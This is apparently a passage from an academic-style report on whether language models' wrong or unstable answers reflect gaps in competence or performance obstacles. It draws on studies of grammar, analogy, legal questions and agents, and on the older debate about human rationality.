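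The fourth domain did not show the effect, and it illustrates how a test with low demands can overstate a model's ability. It used puzzles in which, for example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model must find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, and the right one is $1.50. Small models passed the forced choice because they gave the right answer slightly more probability than the tempting one. But they gave much more probability to odd answers that were not among the options, so the forced choice wrongly suggested that they could solve the puzzle.

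### Whether the probabilities deserve to be called competence

Hu and Levy suggest that, if the distinction applies to language models at all, competence is the information in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words, and performance is what the model does in response to a prompt. A model might have the right information in its probabilities but be unable to use it to answer a question.

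The proposal is hard to fault for word prediction. Training adjusts a model to assign probabilities to the next token, so reading those probabilities directly gets as close as possible to what the model has learned. The proposal extends naturally to grammar, because a model trained on mostly well-formed text should assign higher probability to well-formed sentences.

But the prompted answers in these experiments are probabilities too. Hu and Levy compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" after the question, so prompting and direct measurement both use the same model's output after different pieces of text. The text used in direct measurement is simpler and closer to the model's training. That is a good reason to prefer direct measurement, but it doesn't show that this method measures the model's underlying knowledge while prompting measures only its behaviour.

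A sentence's probability also depends on much besides grammar. It is higher when the sentence is short, uses common words or describes a likely event. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ only in the feature of interest. They must still choose how to score them. Hu and Frank, for example, averaged over tokens in the price puzzles because a longer answer would otherwise be at a disadvantage.

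In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) accepts that a poor method of getting answers out of a model can make it seem less capable than it is, but denies that this is the competence-performance distinction linguists in Chomsky's tradition had in mind. He sees a closer parallel in cases where intervening on a model's activations reveals that it has misrepresented a feature it is able to represent, or where several circuits (parts of the network that each carry out a particular computation) compete to control its output. These cases provide evidence that the model has a capacity its behaviour doesn't always reflect.

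The proposal is even weaker for facts. Most published sentences are grammatical, but the most probable sentence on a subject may be false. If a model gives "Oasis" a higher probability than an obscure band after "The band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk was", this might only reflect how often people write about Oasis. A researcher would at least have to check that "Oasis" becomes more probable when the sentence names the Boardwalk than when it names other clubs. If it does, that is evidence that the model encodes the fact, but not yet that the model believes it.

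### Too little computation

Extra computation can improve a language model's answers, contrary to Katzir's claim that extra resources are useless to it. Almost all current language models are Transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Merrill and Sabharwal showed theoretically that there are many step-by-step problems that a Transformer cannot solve in one pass. If the model first writes out intermediate steps, it gets another pass for every token it writes. Muennighoff and colleagues found that letting a model write more of these "thinking" tokens raised its scores on difficult mathematics and science questions.

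Written steps give the model new text to read as well as more time to compute. An experiment by Geiping and colleagues separates the two effects. Their model, Huginn-0125, can repeat part of its internal computation as often as the researchers choose before it produces a word. In one test item, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks", but after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer.

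The parameters and the sentence were the same throughout, so the model cannot have learned anything between the wrong answer and the right one. This makes limited computation one of the clearest performance factors. A student who can solve a problem on paper but not in her head is a similar case. Extra steps sometimes help with single facts too, but it is less obvious why, since a fact such as where Oasis first played requires no chain of reasoning.

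### Interference between mechanisms

Millière and Rathkopf's third kind of factor comes from studies of networks that learn modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Nanda and colleagues trained a Transformer on these sums. It formed a circuit that implemented a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier continued to worsen its results on new sums. It reached full performance only after later training removed the memorised answers. Zhong and colleagues found that even a fully trained network can contain several circuits for the task, which may interfere with one another.

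This kind of obstacle is the most promising candidate for the reversed question about the Boardwalk. The model may have stored the link between the band and the club, but the mention of a famous band's first gig may activate a different name more strongly. If so, the model should answer "Oasis" once the competing name is suppressed. The evidence from modular addition is indirect, however, because those networks learned one narrow task and researchers could reverse-engineer them.

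Larger models behave in ways that look like interference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the solution was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was improbable. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, but the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy.

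Whether this is a performance factor depends on how the model decodes. Millière and Rathkopf's criterion is whether the cause of the failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes or in other parts. If one mechanism applies the code and a separate tendency to write probable text overrides it, the failures come from interference. But if the model succeeds largely by guessing a probable sentence that roughly fits, the same guessing explains both its successes and its failures, and failure on improbable sentences marks the limit of its ability to decode. We can't tell which is true from the two percentages alone, so Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model to check whether an auxiliary factor is involved.

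### Tokenisation and sampling

Another candidate is tokenisation, the division of text into tokens, because of which the model does not receive the r's in "strawberry" as separate letters. Van Duijn and colleagues include tokenisation among the factors that can affect performance, along with prompt format, text length and restrictions on the form of the answer.

Tokenisation meets Millière and Rathkopf's criterion well, because a separate program splits the text into tokens and has no part in counting. It is also easy to test, because typing the word with a space between the letters usually gives each letter its own token. If the model still miscounts, something else must be wrong. Tokenisation doesn't obviously explain why the Oasis question is harder in one direction, because the program splits the names of the band and the club in much the same way whichever one appears in the question.

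Sampling happens after the model has computed its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, and at a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable one. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) notes that when a model gets a question without worked examples, the temperature determines how stable its answers are across repetitions. When a question is repeated within one conversation, the model may treat the repetition as a hint that its previous answer was inadequate, as people sometimes do. Answers that change within a conversation can therefore have a different cause from answers that change across separate runs.

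The draw takes place outside the network, so it is clearly not part of the model's knowledge. But a wrong name can be blamed on the draw only if "Oasis" was the most probable answer. If another name was more probable, setting the temperature to zero will make the model give a wrong answer every time.

### The dispute over nested agreement

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". But "holds" comes right after the plural noun "cabinets", and "are" comes right after another verb, so a system that looks only at nearby words will get the agreement wrong. Researchers have used sentences like this to test whether a neural network has learned a rule that applies at any depth of nesting.

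*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) examined a language model of the time and found that its mechanisms for agreement could handle only one level of nesting. The network also made some of the same errors as people. Linguists attribute such errors in people to memory, but the network's limit was in the same mechanism that produced its correct answers, so by Millière and Rathkopf's criterion it was a limit of competence.

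Lakretz and colleagues (2022) then tested Transformers and found that people outperformed them on difficult agreement across nested clauses. Lampinen (2023) objected to the comparison because the human participants had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models got the sentences with no introduction to the task. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt as a substitute for that training, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human participants had faced.

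A handful of examples is much more likely to show a model which task it is supposed to do than to teach it how English verbs agree across several clauses. A defender of Lakretz and colleagues could still object that the examples taught the models something they had lacked, and Hu and Levy acknowledge that examples in a prompt give a model an opportunity to learn. But the human participants were trained too, so discounting the models' success for this reason would also mean discounting the human baseline. The examples could instead let a model copy a pattern specific to the test, and the sentences with deeper nesting are the best evidence against this.

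The dispute is now mostly of historical interest. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews recent experiments on agreement in increasingly complex sentences and reports that language models outperform humans. Lampinen's point about matching conditions still applies to any test that compares a trained participant with an unprepared model.

### The dispute over unstable grammaticality judgments

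Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) used inconsistent answers directly as evidence against competence. They gave three language models 80 English sentences and asked about each one, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The title of their paper reports low accuracy, an "absence of response stability" and a bias towards answering yes. They concluded that the models failed to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. People also made mistakes on these sentences, but the researchers attributed the human mistakes to performance factors.

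Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the materials in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They paired each sentence with a version that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, and checked which one the models gave the higher probability. The models ranked the pairs perfectly or almost perfectly in every category except nested clauses, where the human participants were also below chance, at 47.1 per cent. The lower an individual sentence's surprisal (its negative log probability) relative to its partner's, the more likely people were to accept it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

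The original comparison had also given people and models different tasks. People had to press one of two keys, while models could reply in any words, which the researchers coded as right or wrong. Hu and colleagues gave four models the instruction people had seen. The bias towards yes disappeared in all but the oldest, text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. Text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, remained close to chance, although the probabilities they assigned ranked most of the pairs correctly.

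These two models illustrate the gap that Hu and Levy describe. The models' rankings are strong evidence that they had learned the grammar, so the original conclusion was too hasty. However, the reply does not discuss the instability itself, and a model that gives yes and no almost equal probability has no settled verdict. Learning a rule of grammar is different from believing that a given sentence is grammatical. A model's rankings help to show whether it has learned the rule, but its failure to use that information when asked is still a problem for saying that it believes the sentence is grammatical.

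Hu and colleagues also challenged the original study's explanation of people's wrong answers as performance errors. On sentences that used "themselves" for one person, the participants fell into two groups. Some rejected the sentences that the researchers had marked as wrong, and others accepted everything. Forty-three per cent of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the study counted as ungrammatical. If these were performance errors, the obstacle would have to affect only one group of speakers. It is simpler to suppose that the two groups speak slightly different varieties of English. An appeal to performance can therefore fail for people as well, when a difference in competence explains the pattern better.

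The models in this dispute are also several generations old. When *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* tested GPT-4o on similar sentences, the model gave "The student the teacher the school had hired accepted saw Kelly" full marks for grammar and attributed its complexity to nesting. It gave "The price of the tables are on the table" two out of seven and correctly identified the agreement error. It also gave full marks to "Rats rats rat rat rats", which is grammatical if "rat" is a verb. But its analysis of that five-word sentence contained seven words, not counting those it added in brackets. A model can apparently still judge a sentence correctly while misdescribing its structure, much as speakers can be wrong about the rules they follow.

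### Is counting part of making an analogy?

Some obstacles are hard to separate from the capacity itself. In one kind of analogy puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that language models could match or surpass the average person on such puzzles and on other new analogy problems.

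Critics suspected the models relied on the familiar order of the alphabet. The commentary *Response* (2023) placed a fictional alphabet before the puzzles, beginning x y l k w b f z t n. In this alphabet, if "x y l" changes to "x y w", then "b f z" should change to "b f n", because the last letter again moves two places. A system with a general ability to see analogies should do about as well with this alphabet as with the usual one, because only the order of the letters is new.

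Lewis and Mitchell made this into a graded test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They tested people and GPT models with the ordinary alphabet, alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and an alphabet of symbols. The models did worse with shuffled alphabets, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. To check whether the models could follow the new order, they had also asked which letter came directly after or before a given one, and the models mostly answered correctly.

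Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that models can generalise to these puzzles too. As Millière and Rathkopf summarise the argument, a shuffled alphabet requires the model to count positions, and models count unreliably unless they can write and run code, for example with a Python interpreter. Counting would then be an extra demand, and the poor scores would not show a lack of analogical ability. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of their steps, but that this may take little effort, especially when they can look back at the alphabet.

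Whether counting is an obstacle or part of the task depends on the puzzle. Counting and analogy are different abilities in general, but the relation in the puzzle about ABC and ABE is "two places further on", and applying it to MNO requires some grasp of "two". Other puzzles move a letter by only one place. Lewis and Mitchell's check suggests that models can take a single step in the new alphabet, so counting is a weaker excuse for failing those puzzles.

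Millière and Rathkopf's criterion depends on how the models solve the ordinary version. A model might work out the relation in one process and find the right letter in another. If a shuffled alphabet disrupts only the second process, the model's ability to recognize the analogy is intact. Or the model might succeed because it has encountered the sequence M, N, O, P, Q many times. In that case the new alphabet removes what produced the right answers, and the model has no further ability for counting to obstruct.

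One could test whether counting is the obstacle by printing a number next to every letter of the shuffled alphabet, so that the model no longer needs to count through the list. Lewis and Mitchell's check could also include questions that ask the model to move two places through the alphabet, with no analogy involved. If a model failed these questions but solved the analogies once the letters had numbers, counting would be the obstacle. If the numbers made no difference, Webb and colleagues would need another explanation.

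Giving the model a Python interpreter provides similar evidence but also changes what is being tested. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a capacity missing from a language model alone may arise in a larger system that includes its tools. But to write a program that moves the last letter two places, the model must already have found the relation between ABC and ABE, and the interpreter only does the counting. If the program instead searched through possible rules until one fitted the example, the interpreter would also be doing part of the analogy. One can tell which happened by reading the program.

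## Random slips, systematic errors and the dispute over human rationality

Psychologists and philosophers were arguing about whether to excuse people's errors in this way decades before anyone tested a language model on analogies. From the early 1970s, experiments seemed to show that ordinary adults break simple rules of logic and probability. Some researchers concluded that people reason by bad rules. Others replied that people have good rules but sometimes fail to apply them, which is a performance explanation.

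Much of the argument concerned the selection task, a puzzle from a 1966 study by the psychologist Peter Wason. In one version, four cards each have one half masked. Card A has a circle on its visible left half, and card B has no circle on its visible left half. Card C has a circle on its visible right half, and card D has no circle on its visible right half. The solver has to say which masks they need to remove to find out whether, on these cards, a circle on the left always goes with a circle on the right. The answer is A and D, because only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right would break the rule, and neither B nor C can be such a card.

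The philosopher Stephen Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reports that only five of 128 university students got this right. The two most common wrong answers were A and C together, and A alone. Experimenters then had some students take the masks off A and D, and they found a circle under each. Many who had chosen only A agreed that D broke the rule but still insisted that they had needed to see only A. People who have made a careless mistake usually recognise it when somebody points it out.

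### Cohen's argument that competence cannot be irrational

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended human reason in a 1981 article, *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (reprinted in 2008). He found it odd that the students who fail these tests go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. His main argument, however, doesn't depend on how any experiment turned out. In Stich's reconstruction, it goes roughly as follows:

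1. A theory of how people ought to reason has to rest on intuitions, meaning people's immediate and untaught judgments about whether particular inferences are right.
2. The best such theory is the simplest set of principles that captures most of these intuitions. A few may fall outside it, much as real gases depart slightly from the ideal gas laws.
3. A psychological theory of reasoning competence has to describe and predict the same intuitions, and it idealises them in the same way.
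4. The two theories therefore contain the same principles, so people's competence cannot fall short of the norm.

If this is right, the mistakes in the experiments must be performance errors. Cohen accepts that people often reason badly, because their attention wanders or their memory fails. But he thinks these failures reveal no more about their competence than a slip of the tongue reveals about a speaker's grammar. If people had a different competence, their intuitions would differ too, and we would have to revise the norm to match.

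Someone could argue similarly about a language model, inferring its beliefs from most of its answers and treating the rest as performance errors. But those beliefs could still be false, since most of its answers about the Boardwalk might name the wrong band.

### Stich's reply

Stich turns the comparison with grammar against Cohen. French and Korean speakers have very different linguistic competences, so Stich asks why everyone should have the same competence for reasoning. The only answer he finds in Cohen is a brief suggestion that this competence may be innate. Stich calls this gratuitous because whether people differ in this competence is an empirical question, and he thinks the experiments make it very plausible that they do.

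If competences differ, Cohen's method produces several norms and no way to choose between them. If he says that each person's competence is right for that person, a stupid inference becomes a good one for anybody whose competence allows it. Stich thinks we should conclude instead that the competence is stupid too. Cohen could side with the majority, but there may not be one, and a majority can reason badly. Most people, for example, seem to ignore regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

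Stich himself proposes that we judge an inference by the principles that experts in reasoning accept after reflection. The reflection matters because experts' first answers can be poor. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) describes a well-known experiment about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. When graduate students in decision science ranked statements about her by probability, 85 per cent put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The first cannot be more probable than the second, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The students had studied statistics, and experts accept the principle they broke without hesitation.

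In a later reply to Cohen in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, Stich (1991) concedes that subjects may misunderstand a question or bring in extra premises, and that it is often hard to separate competence from motivation, attention and memory. Psychologists might therefore be wrong to blame someone's competence in any particular case, but he sees no reason why they must be wrong in every case. The same reasoning applies to a model that has given 50 wrong answers. Each answer might be explained as a performance error when considered separately, but it doesn't follow that all 50 were performance errors.

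### When the competence itself is at fault

Samuels and colleagues explain that both sides borrowed Chomsky's picture of competence as a set of internal rules. In this debate, a person's reasoning competence is a "psycho-logic", a body of principles that the person normally uses, without being aware of it, to draw inferences. People make a performance error when they draw an inference that their psycho-logic does not support, and a competence error when they follow a psycho-logic that is defective.

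Grammar has no equivalent of a competence error. If two healthy adults have different grammars, they speak different languages or dialects, and it makes no sense to ask which grammar is correct. Reasoning, however, can be incorrect, at least for those who take their standards from logic and probability theory. Factual beliefs can also be incorrect, so a model that has stored the wrong band for the Boardwalk and reports it is making something like a competence error. Removing an obstacle to its performance would not help, because its answer already matches its belief.

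A defective competence can be difficult to distinguish from one that works only on certain material. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of having the disease. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby asked 25 Stanford students to work out this chance from a problem stated in terms of rates and chances. Three got it right and 14 said 95 per cent. When the problem instead described the test in numbers of people and asked how many of those who tested positive would be ill, 38 out of 50 students were right.

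Cosmides and Tooby propose that humans evolved a mechanism for reasoning about how often things happen, and that only the second wording engages it. On this account, the students who failed the first version may have had a rule that takes only frequencies as input, rather than a general rule of probability that percentages kept them from applying. A defender of the general rule would have to show that people use it elsewhere. Either way, chance lapses of attention cannot explain a difference this large between two wordings.

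### Using individual differences to test for slips

In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed to test performance explanations by looking at which people make which mistakes. They discuss four ways to explain a wrong answer without calling the person irrational:

- A slip: the person's attention or memory lapsed for a moment. Stanovich and West call this a performance error.
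- A computational limitation: the person lacks the mental capacity the task requires, so the mistake should come back if they take the test again.
- A wrong norm: the experimenter is marking the answer by a standard that doesn't apply to the problem.
- A different reading of the task: the person has correctly answered a question other than the one the experimenter had in mind.

Stanovich and West use "performance error" more narrowly than Chomsky. The memory limit that makes nested clauses hard to follow is always there, so they would call it a computational limitation. Cohen sometimes counted such limits as performance errors. In this report, a passing lapse and a lasting limit can both be performance factors, but only the lapse produces a slip.

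Stanovich and West found that, on nearly every type of task they examined, people who missed one item tended to miss similar items. This is evidence against the proposal that all errors are slips, because a mistake caused by momentary distraction should barely predict how the same person will do on the next problem. Scores on different tasks were also often correlated, at roughly 0.25 to 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

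They also compared the students' scores with their results on the Scholastic Assessment Test (SAT), an American university entrance exam, which they used as a measure of cognitive ability. Every correlation in the table is statistically significant. The negative ones are for tasks where a high score means more bias.

| Task | Correlation with SAT, experiment 1 (about 180 students) | Correlation with SAT, experiment 2 (about 530 students) |
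|---|---|---|
| Judging logic when it conflicts with what is believable | 0.470 | 0.410 |
| Selection task | 0.394 | not used |
| Weighing statistics against a vivid personal story | 0.347 | 0.376 |
| Evaluating arguments regardless of one's own opinion | 0.358 | 0.371 |
| Judging from data whether two things are related | not used | 0.239 |
| Testing a hypothesis while changing several things at once | not used | −0.223 |
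| Judging a decision by how it happened to turn out | not used | −0.172 |
| Judging a decision more harshly when a better outcome is easy to imagine | not used | −0.208 |
| All seven tasks of experiment 2 combined | | 0.547 |

Stanovich and West conclude that slips are a minor factor and that limits on computation explain a moderate part of the errors. SAT results had a correlation of 0.547 with the combined score, so they account for about 30 per cent of its variation. The figure would probably be higher in the general population, where ability varies more than it does among university students. But some students whose SAT results were below the group's average solved the problems, so the limits are not absolute.

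The correlations are weaker evidence against the slip explanation than they look. Some people are more easily distracted than others and would make more slips on every task, so their errors would correlate even though each one was a passing lapse. But distraction doesn't explain why the errors take the same form. Distracted people should make all sorts of choices in the selection task, whereas the students kept choosing A and C, or A alone.

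Overconfidence is another error with a definite direction. According to Samuels and colleagues, when people answer fairly hard factual questions and say they are completely certain, they are typically right only about 80 per cent of the time. Random lapses would make people too cautious about as often as too confident. Stanovich and West found that this bias barely correlates with cognitive ability, so limited capacity is not a good explanation for it either.

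To find out whether the norm is wrong, Stanovich and West borrow an idea from the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky. If people move towards the experimenter's answer as they understand a problem better, that supports the norm, and if they don't, the norm becomes doubtful. Slovic and Tversky tried this in 1974 with a problem about choosing between gambles, where many people violate a standard axiom of decision theory. They showed people an argument for the axiom and one against it. People found the argument against it at least as convincing and did not tend to change their choices to fit the axiom.

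### What a majority vote removes

Slips are easier to test for in a language model than in a person. Someone who takes the selection task twice may remember it, but a model can answer the same question many times in separate conversations, with the same parameters and no memory of its earlier answers. If a wrong answer is a slip, it should be occasional, and most answers should be right over enough runs. An error that keeps recurring under the same conditions must have a lasting cause, which might be a standing limitation, a false belief, or the lack of any belief on the subject.

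A vote over repeated runs does nothing about variation between wordings, however, and can make it worse. Imagine a model that always names either Oasis or one particular rival when someone asks which band made its debut at the Boardwalk. With wording 1 it says "Oasis" in 80 per cent of runs, and with wording 2 in only 30 per cent. If the runs are independent, a majority vote has these chances of producing "Oasis":

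| | Single run | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Wording 2 | 30% | 16% | 2% |

With one run of each wording, the model's answers contradict each other 62 per cent of the time. Taking a vote of 25 runs for each wording raises this to 98 per cent. Voting removes nearly all the randomness and leaves a stable disagreement between the two wordings. It is reasonable to call the rival's name a slip under wording 1, but under wording 2 "Oasis" is the unusual answer. Anyone who thinks the model believes the truth about Oasis therefore has to identify a lasting obstacle that wording 2 creates.

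Pooling the runs from both wordings doesn't solve the problem, because the winner then depends on which wordings the experimenter happened to include. An equal mixture gives "Oasis" 55 per cent of the votes, but adding a third wording as unfavourable as wording 2 lowers this to 47 per cent.

Calderon and colleagues' majority rule filtered out most random slips, so most of the models' failures on reversed questions in their study need an explanation other than chance.

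### Legal questions with no stable verdict

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured variation across identical runs. They chose 500 hard cases, all US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into the facts and the best arguments for each side, and to change the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. They then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 verdicts differed from the others.

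Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 per cent. The model o1, tested on 50 of the questions, was unstable on 14. These models are all from 2024, and the large differences between them are a reason not to assume similar percentages for other models.

The three main models ran at a temperature of zero, which should have ruled out random picks, whereas o1's temperature was fixed at 1. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cannot say for certain why the other three models' answers still varied, because the companies do not disclose how they run the models. One possible cause is that computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. When two words are almost equally probable, such differences could change which one the model picks, and the rest of a long legal analysis could then change too.

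If that is the cause, the inconsistency is random like a slip, but the model may not have a settled verdict underneath. An expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the same arguments differently. A judge who found two sides evenly matched and leaned one way on Monday and the other on Tuesday would not have a hidden belief about who should win. The slip explanation is more plausible for questions where almost all 20 runs agreed, and GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of these.

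Even a unanimous verdict did not indicate accuracy. GPT-4o agreed with the court in 53.9 per cent of its answers, Claude in 52.9 per cent and Gemini in 46.4 per cent, all close to chance. Yet any two of the models agreed at least 70 per cent of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have biased the questions towards one side, or that the models had similar training. Either would be a shared influence that more runs could not remove. Instability was much less widely shared. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, and the correlations between their stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18.

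### Agents that are consistently wrong

More recent models can also make the same mistake repeatedly. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The agents answered 200 questions that required combining facts from different documents. They could search for a document, open it or give a final answer. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

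Mehta counted a model as consistent on a question if its ten runs contained no more than two different sequences of actions. When models were consistent, they reached the right answer on 82 to 87 per cent of questions, depending on the model. When there were four or more sequences, they did so on 41 to 65 per cent. The gap is partly because hard questions make models both less consistent and less accurate. But each model was also consistent and wrong on 5.5 to 10 per cent of the questions.

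The automatic marking counted some correct, consistent answers as errors because it was strict about how names were written. For example, it rejected "Pasek and Paul" where the official answer was "Pasek & Paul". One person checked the consistent answers to hard questions that had been marked wrong, and judged that about 30 per cent were correct apart from their form and the rest were real mistakes.

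A majority vote over three runs raised Llama's accuracy only from 73.6 to 75.6 per cent, and the other three models gained less than one percentage point each. In earlier work on models that reason without tools, majority voting had raised accuracy by 5 to 17 points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed was more useful. Llama, GPT-5 and Claude were then right on 87 to 88 per cent of the questions they answered, though they left 38 to 46 per cent unanswered. Gemini reached only 73.4 per cent under the same rule, hardly better than its accuracy on a single run.

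Mehta argues that an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path. This may well be why a run fails to recover. But if the early action were a slip, it would vary from run to run, and a vote across runs would usually correct it. When all the runs go wrong in the same way, the cause must be something that persists across them, perhaps a misreading of the question, a weakness in the search tool or a false belief already in the model. The agents were working from documents they had looked up, so a consistently wrong answer is also poor evidence about what the model itself had stored.

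## When the appeal to performance can be refuted and when it cannot

When a model makes the same mistake on every run, someone who thinks it has the right belief can still blame an obstacle that is there on every run. If this reply is always available, no set of answers could count against the claim that the model has the belief. Linguists have argued about the same problem in their own field for decades.

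### The wastebasket charge

Critics of Chomsky's approach complain that linguists could attribute anything a grammar failed to predict to performance. Goldberg and Gonzálvez-García called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card". An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) argues that linguistics students learned not to waste time on performance, so the field neglected questions such as how people cope with hesitations and speech errors in conversation.

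Dupre (2021), in *Realism and Observation*, defends the distinction between competence and performance using the rule that an English sentence must have a pronounced subject. "I am hungry" is fine and "am hungry" is not, whereas Spanish speakers can say "tengo hambre" ("have hunger"). Although it was not designed to, the rule also explains why English speakers say "it's raining", with an "it" that refers to nothing, while Spanish speakers just say "llueve". But English speakers also say "found it", "love you" and "hated it". Most linguists in Chomsky's tradition keep the rule and attribute these utterances to performance, on the grounds that speakers leave out the subject when the context makes it obvious.

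Dupre argues that evidence can still count against the rule. Calling an utterance a performance effect means that something other than grammar mainly explains it, so it falls to researchers who study memory, perception or people's intentions to explain it. If they can't either, the classification is doubtful. The short-cut explanation does imply something about how people speak, namely that they will keep the subject when the listener couldn't otherwise tell who is meant. However, Dupre concedes that there is no way to separate competence from performance without relying on linguistic theory.

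He also thinks linguists shouldn't make the grammar fit every utterance. They could add exceptions for "found it" and the other cases, but the grammar would become too complicated for children to learn from the limited speech they hear. A grammar that ruled out sentences of 13,956 words or more would make a correct prediction, but that restriction would make the grammar less plausible.

The linguist William Labov, in *Some Observations on the Foundation of Linguistics*, describes two ways the appeal to performance can continue indefinitely. If performance has its own rules, speakers must have a competence for those rules, and a further set of performance rules for applying that competence, and so on. And when linguists disagree about whether a sentence is acceptable, they often resort to describing the "dialect" of a single person, usually the theorist. Someone who attributes a belief to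 a model can similarly narrow the conditions that count as normal until only the right answers are left.

Chomsky wrote that when critics ask linguists to show that their constructions are psychologically real, the linguists can only repeat their evidence and their explanations. Botha (1979), in *Methodological Bases of a Progressive Mentalism*, calls this response nonrational. If the evidence was weak enough to invite the challenge, there is no point in repeating it. Botha contrasts this response with the work of Bahcall and Davis, who looked for new evidence to test the theory of how the sun produces energy. He requires claims about the mind to be tested against evidence that is new and different in kind from the intuitions they were meant to explain. He also says that nobody should protect such claims from refutation "in objectionable ways", but does not specify which ways are objectionable.

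Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, traces the complaint that theories of competence aren't empirical to the 1970s, when Ringen compared generative grammar to logic and pure mathematics. Slezak thinks the critics misunderstand what such a theory is. He likens it to Descartes's proposal that we judge distance with two eyes by an unconscious calculation like a surveyor's triangulation. We can't observe the calculation, but we can test the proposal, because the judgment should depend on the angle between the eyes.

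When a language model makes the error, people who study tokenisation, training or the model's internal mechanisms have to explain it. If they can find nothing that interferes with the model's answer to the reversed question about the Boardwalk, the performance explanation still has no evidence to support it.

### Rescues that predict something and rescues that don't

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To predict anything, a physicist also has to assume that the instruments work and that nothing else disturbs the result. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. W. V. Quine later extended the point to everything we believe. He held that we can keep any belief, whatever happens, if we change enough of the others.

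The claim that a model believes *p* predicts its answers only if we also assume that the model understands the question, that it tends to report what it believes, and that nothing interferes. A wrong answer shows that the claim or one of these assumptions is false, but not which one, so a defender can consistently reject an assumption and keep the claim.

Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists protect the core of a theory in this way, but distinguished between the changes they make to the surrounding assumptions. A change is progressive if it correctly predicts something new. A research programme degenerates if its changes only accommodate failures that have already happened. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should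 be. Observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Mercury also strayed, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody could find it. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it. Vulcan was still a respectable proposal, because astronomers knew where to look for it and could find out that they were wrong.

Dupre rejects part of this picture. He argues that setting an utterance aside as mere performance doesn't generally count against a grammar, because the utterance has a different cause and is irrelevant to whether the grammar is true. That seems right once somebody has found the other cause. Until then, the grammarian is assuming that one exists, and it is fair to ask, as Lakatos does, what else the assumption predicts.

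### Sixty yeses in a hundred

Suppose an experimenter asks a model whether *p* is true in 100 equivalent wordings, and it answers yes to 60 of them. If the chance of a yes is *q* each time and the answers are independent, the probability of exactly 60 yeses is C(100, 60) × *q*⁶⁰ × (1 − *q*)⁴⁰, where C(100, 60) is the number of ways to choose 60 wordings out of 100. The table gives this probability for six hypotheses.

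| Hypothesis | Chance of a yes | Probability of exactly 60 yeses |
|---|---|---|
| Believes *p*, errs 40% of the time | 0.6 | 8.1% |
| Believes not-*p*, errs 60% of the time | 0.6 | 8.1% |
| Has no belief, says yes 60% of the time | 0.6 | 8.1% |
| Believes *p*, errs 10% of the time | 0.9 | 2.5 in 10¹⁵ |
| Believes not-*p*, errs 10% of the time | 0.1 | 2 in 10³⁴ |
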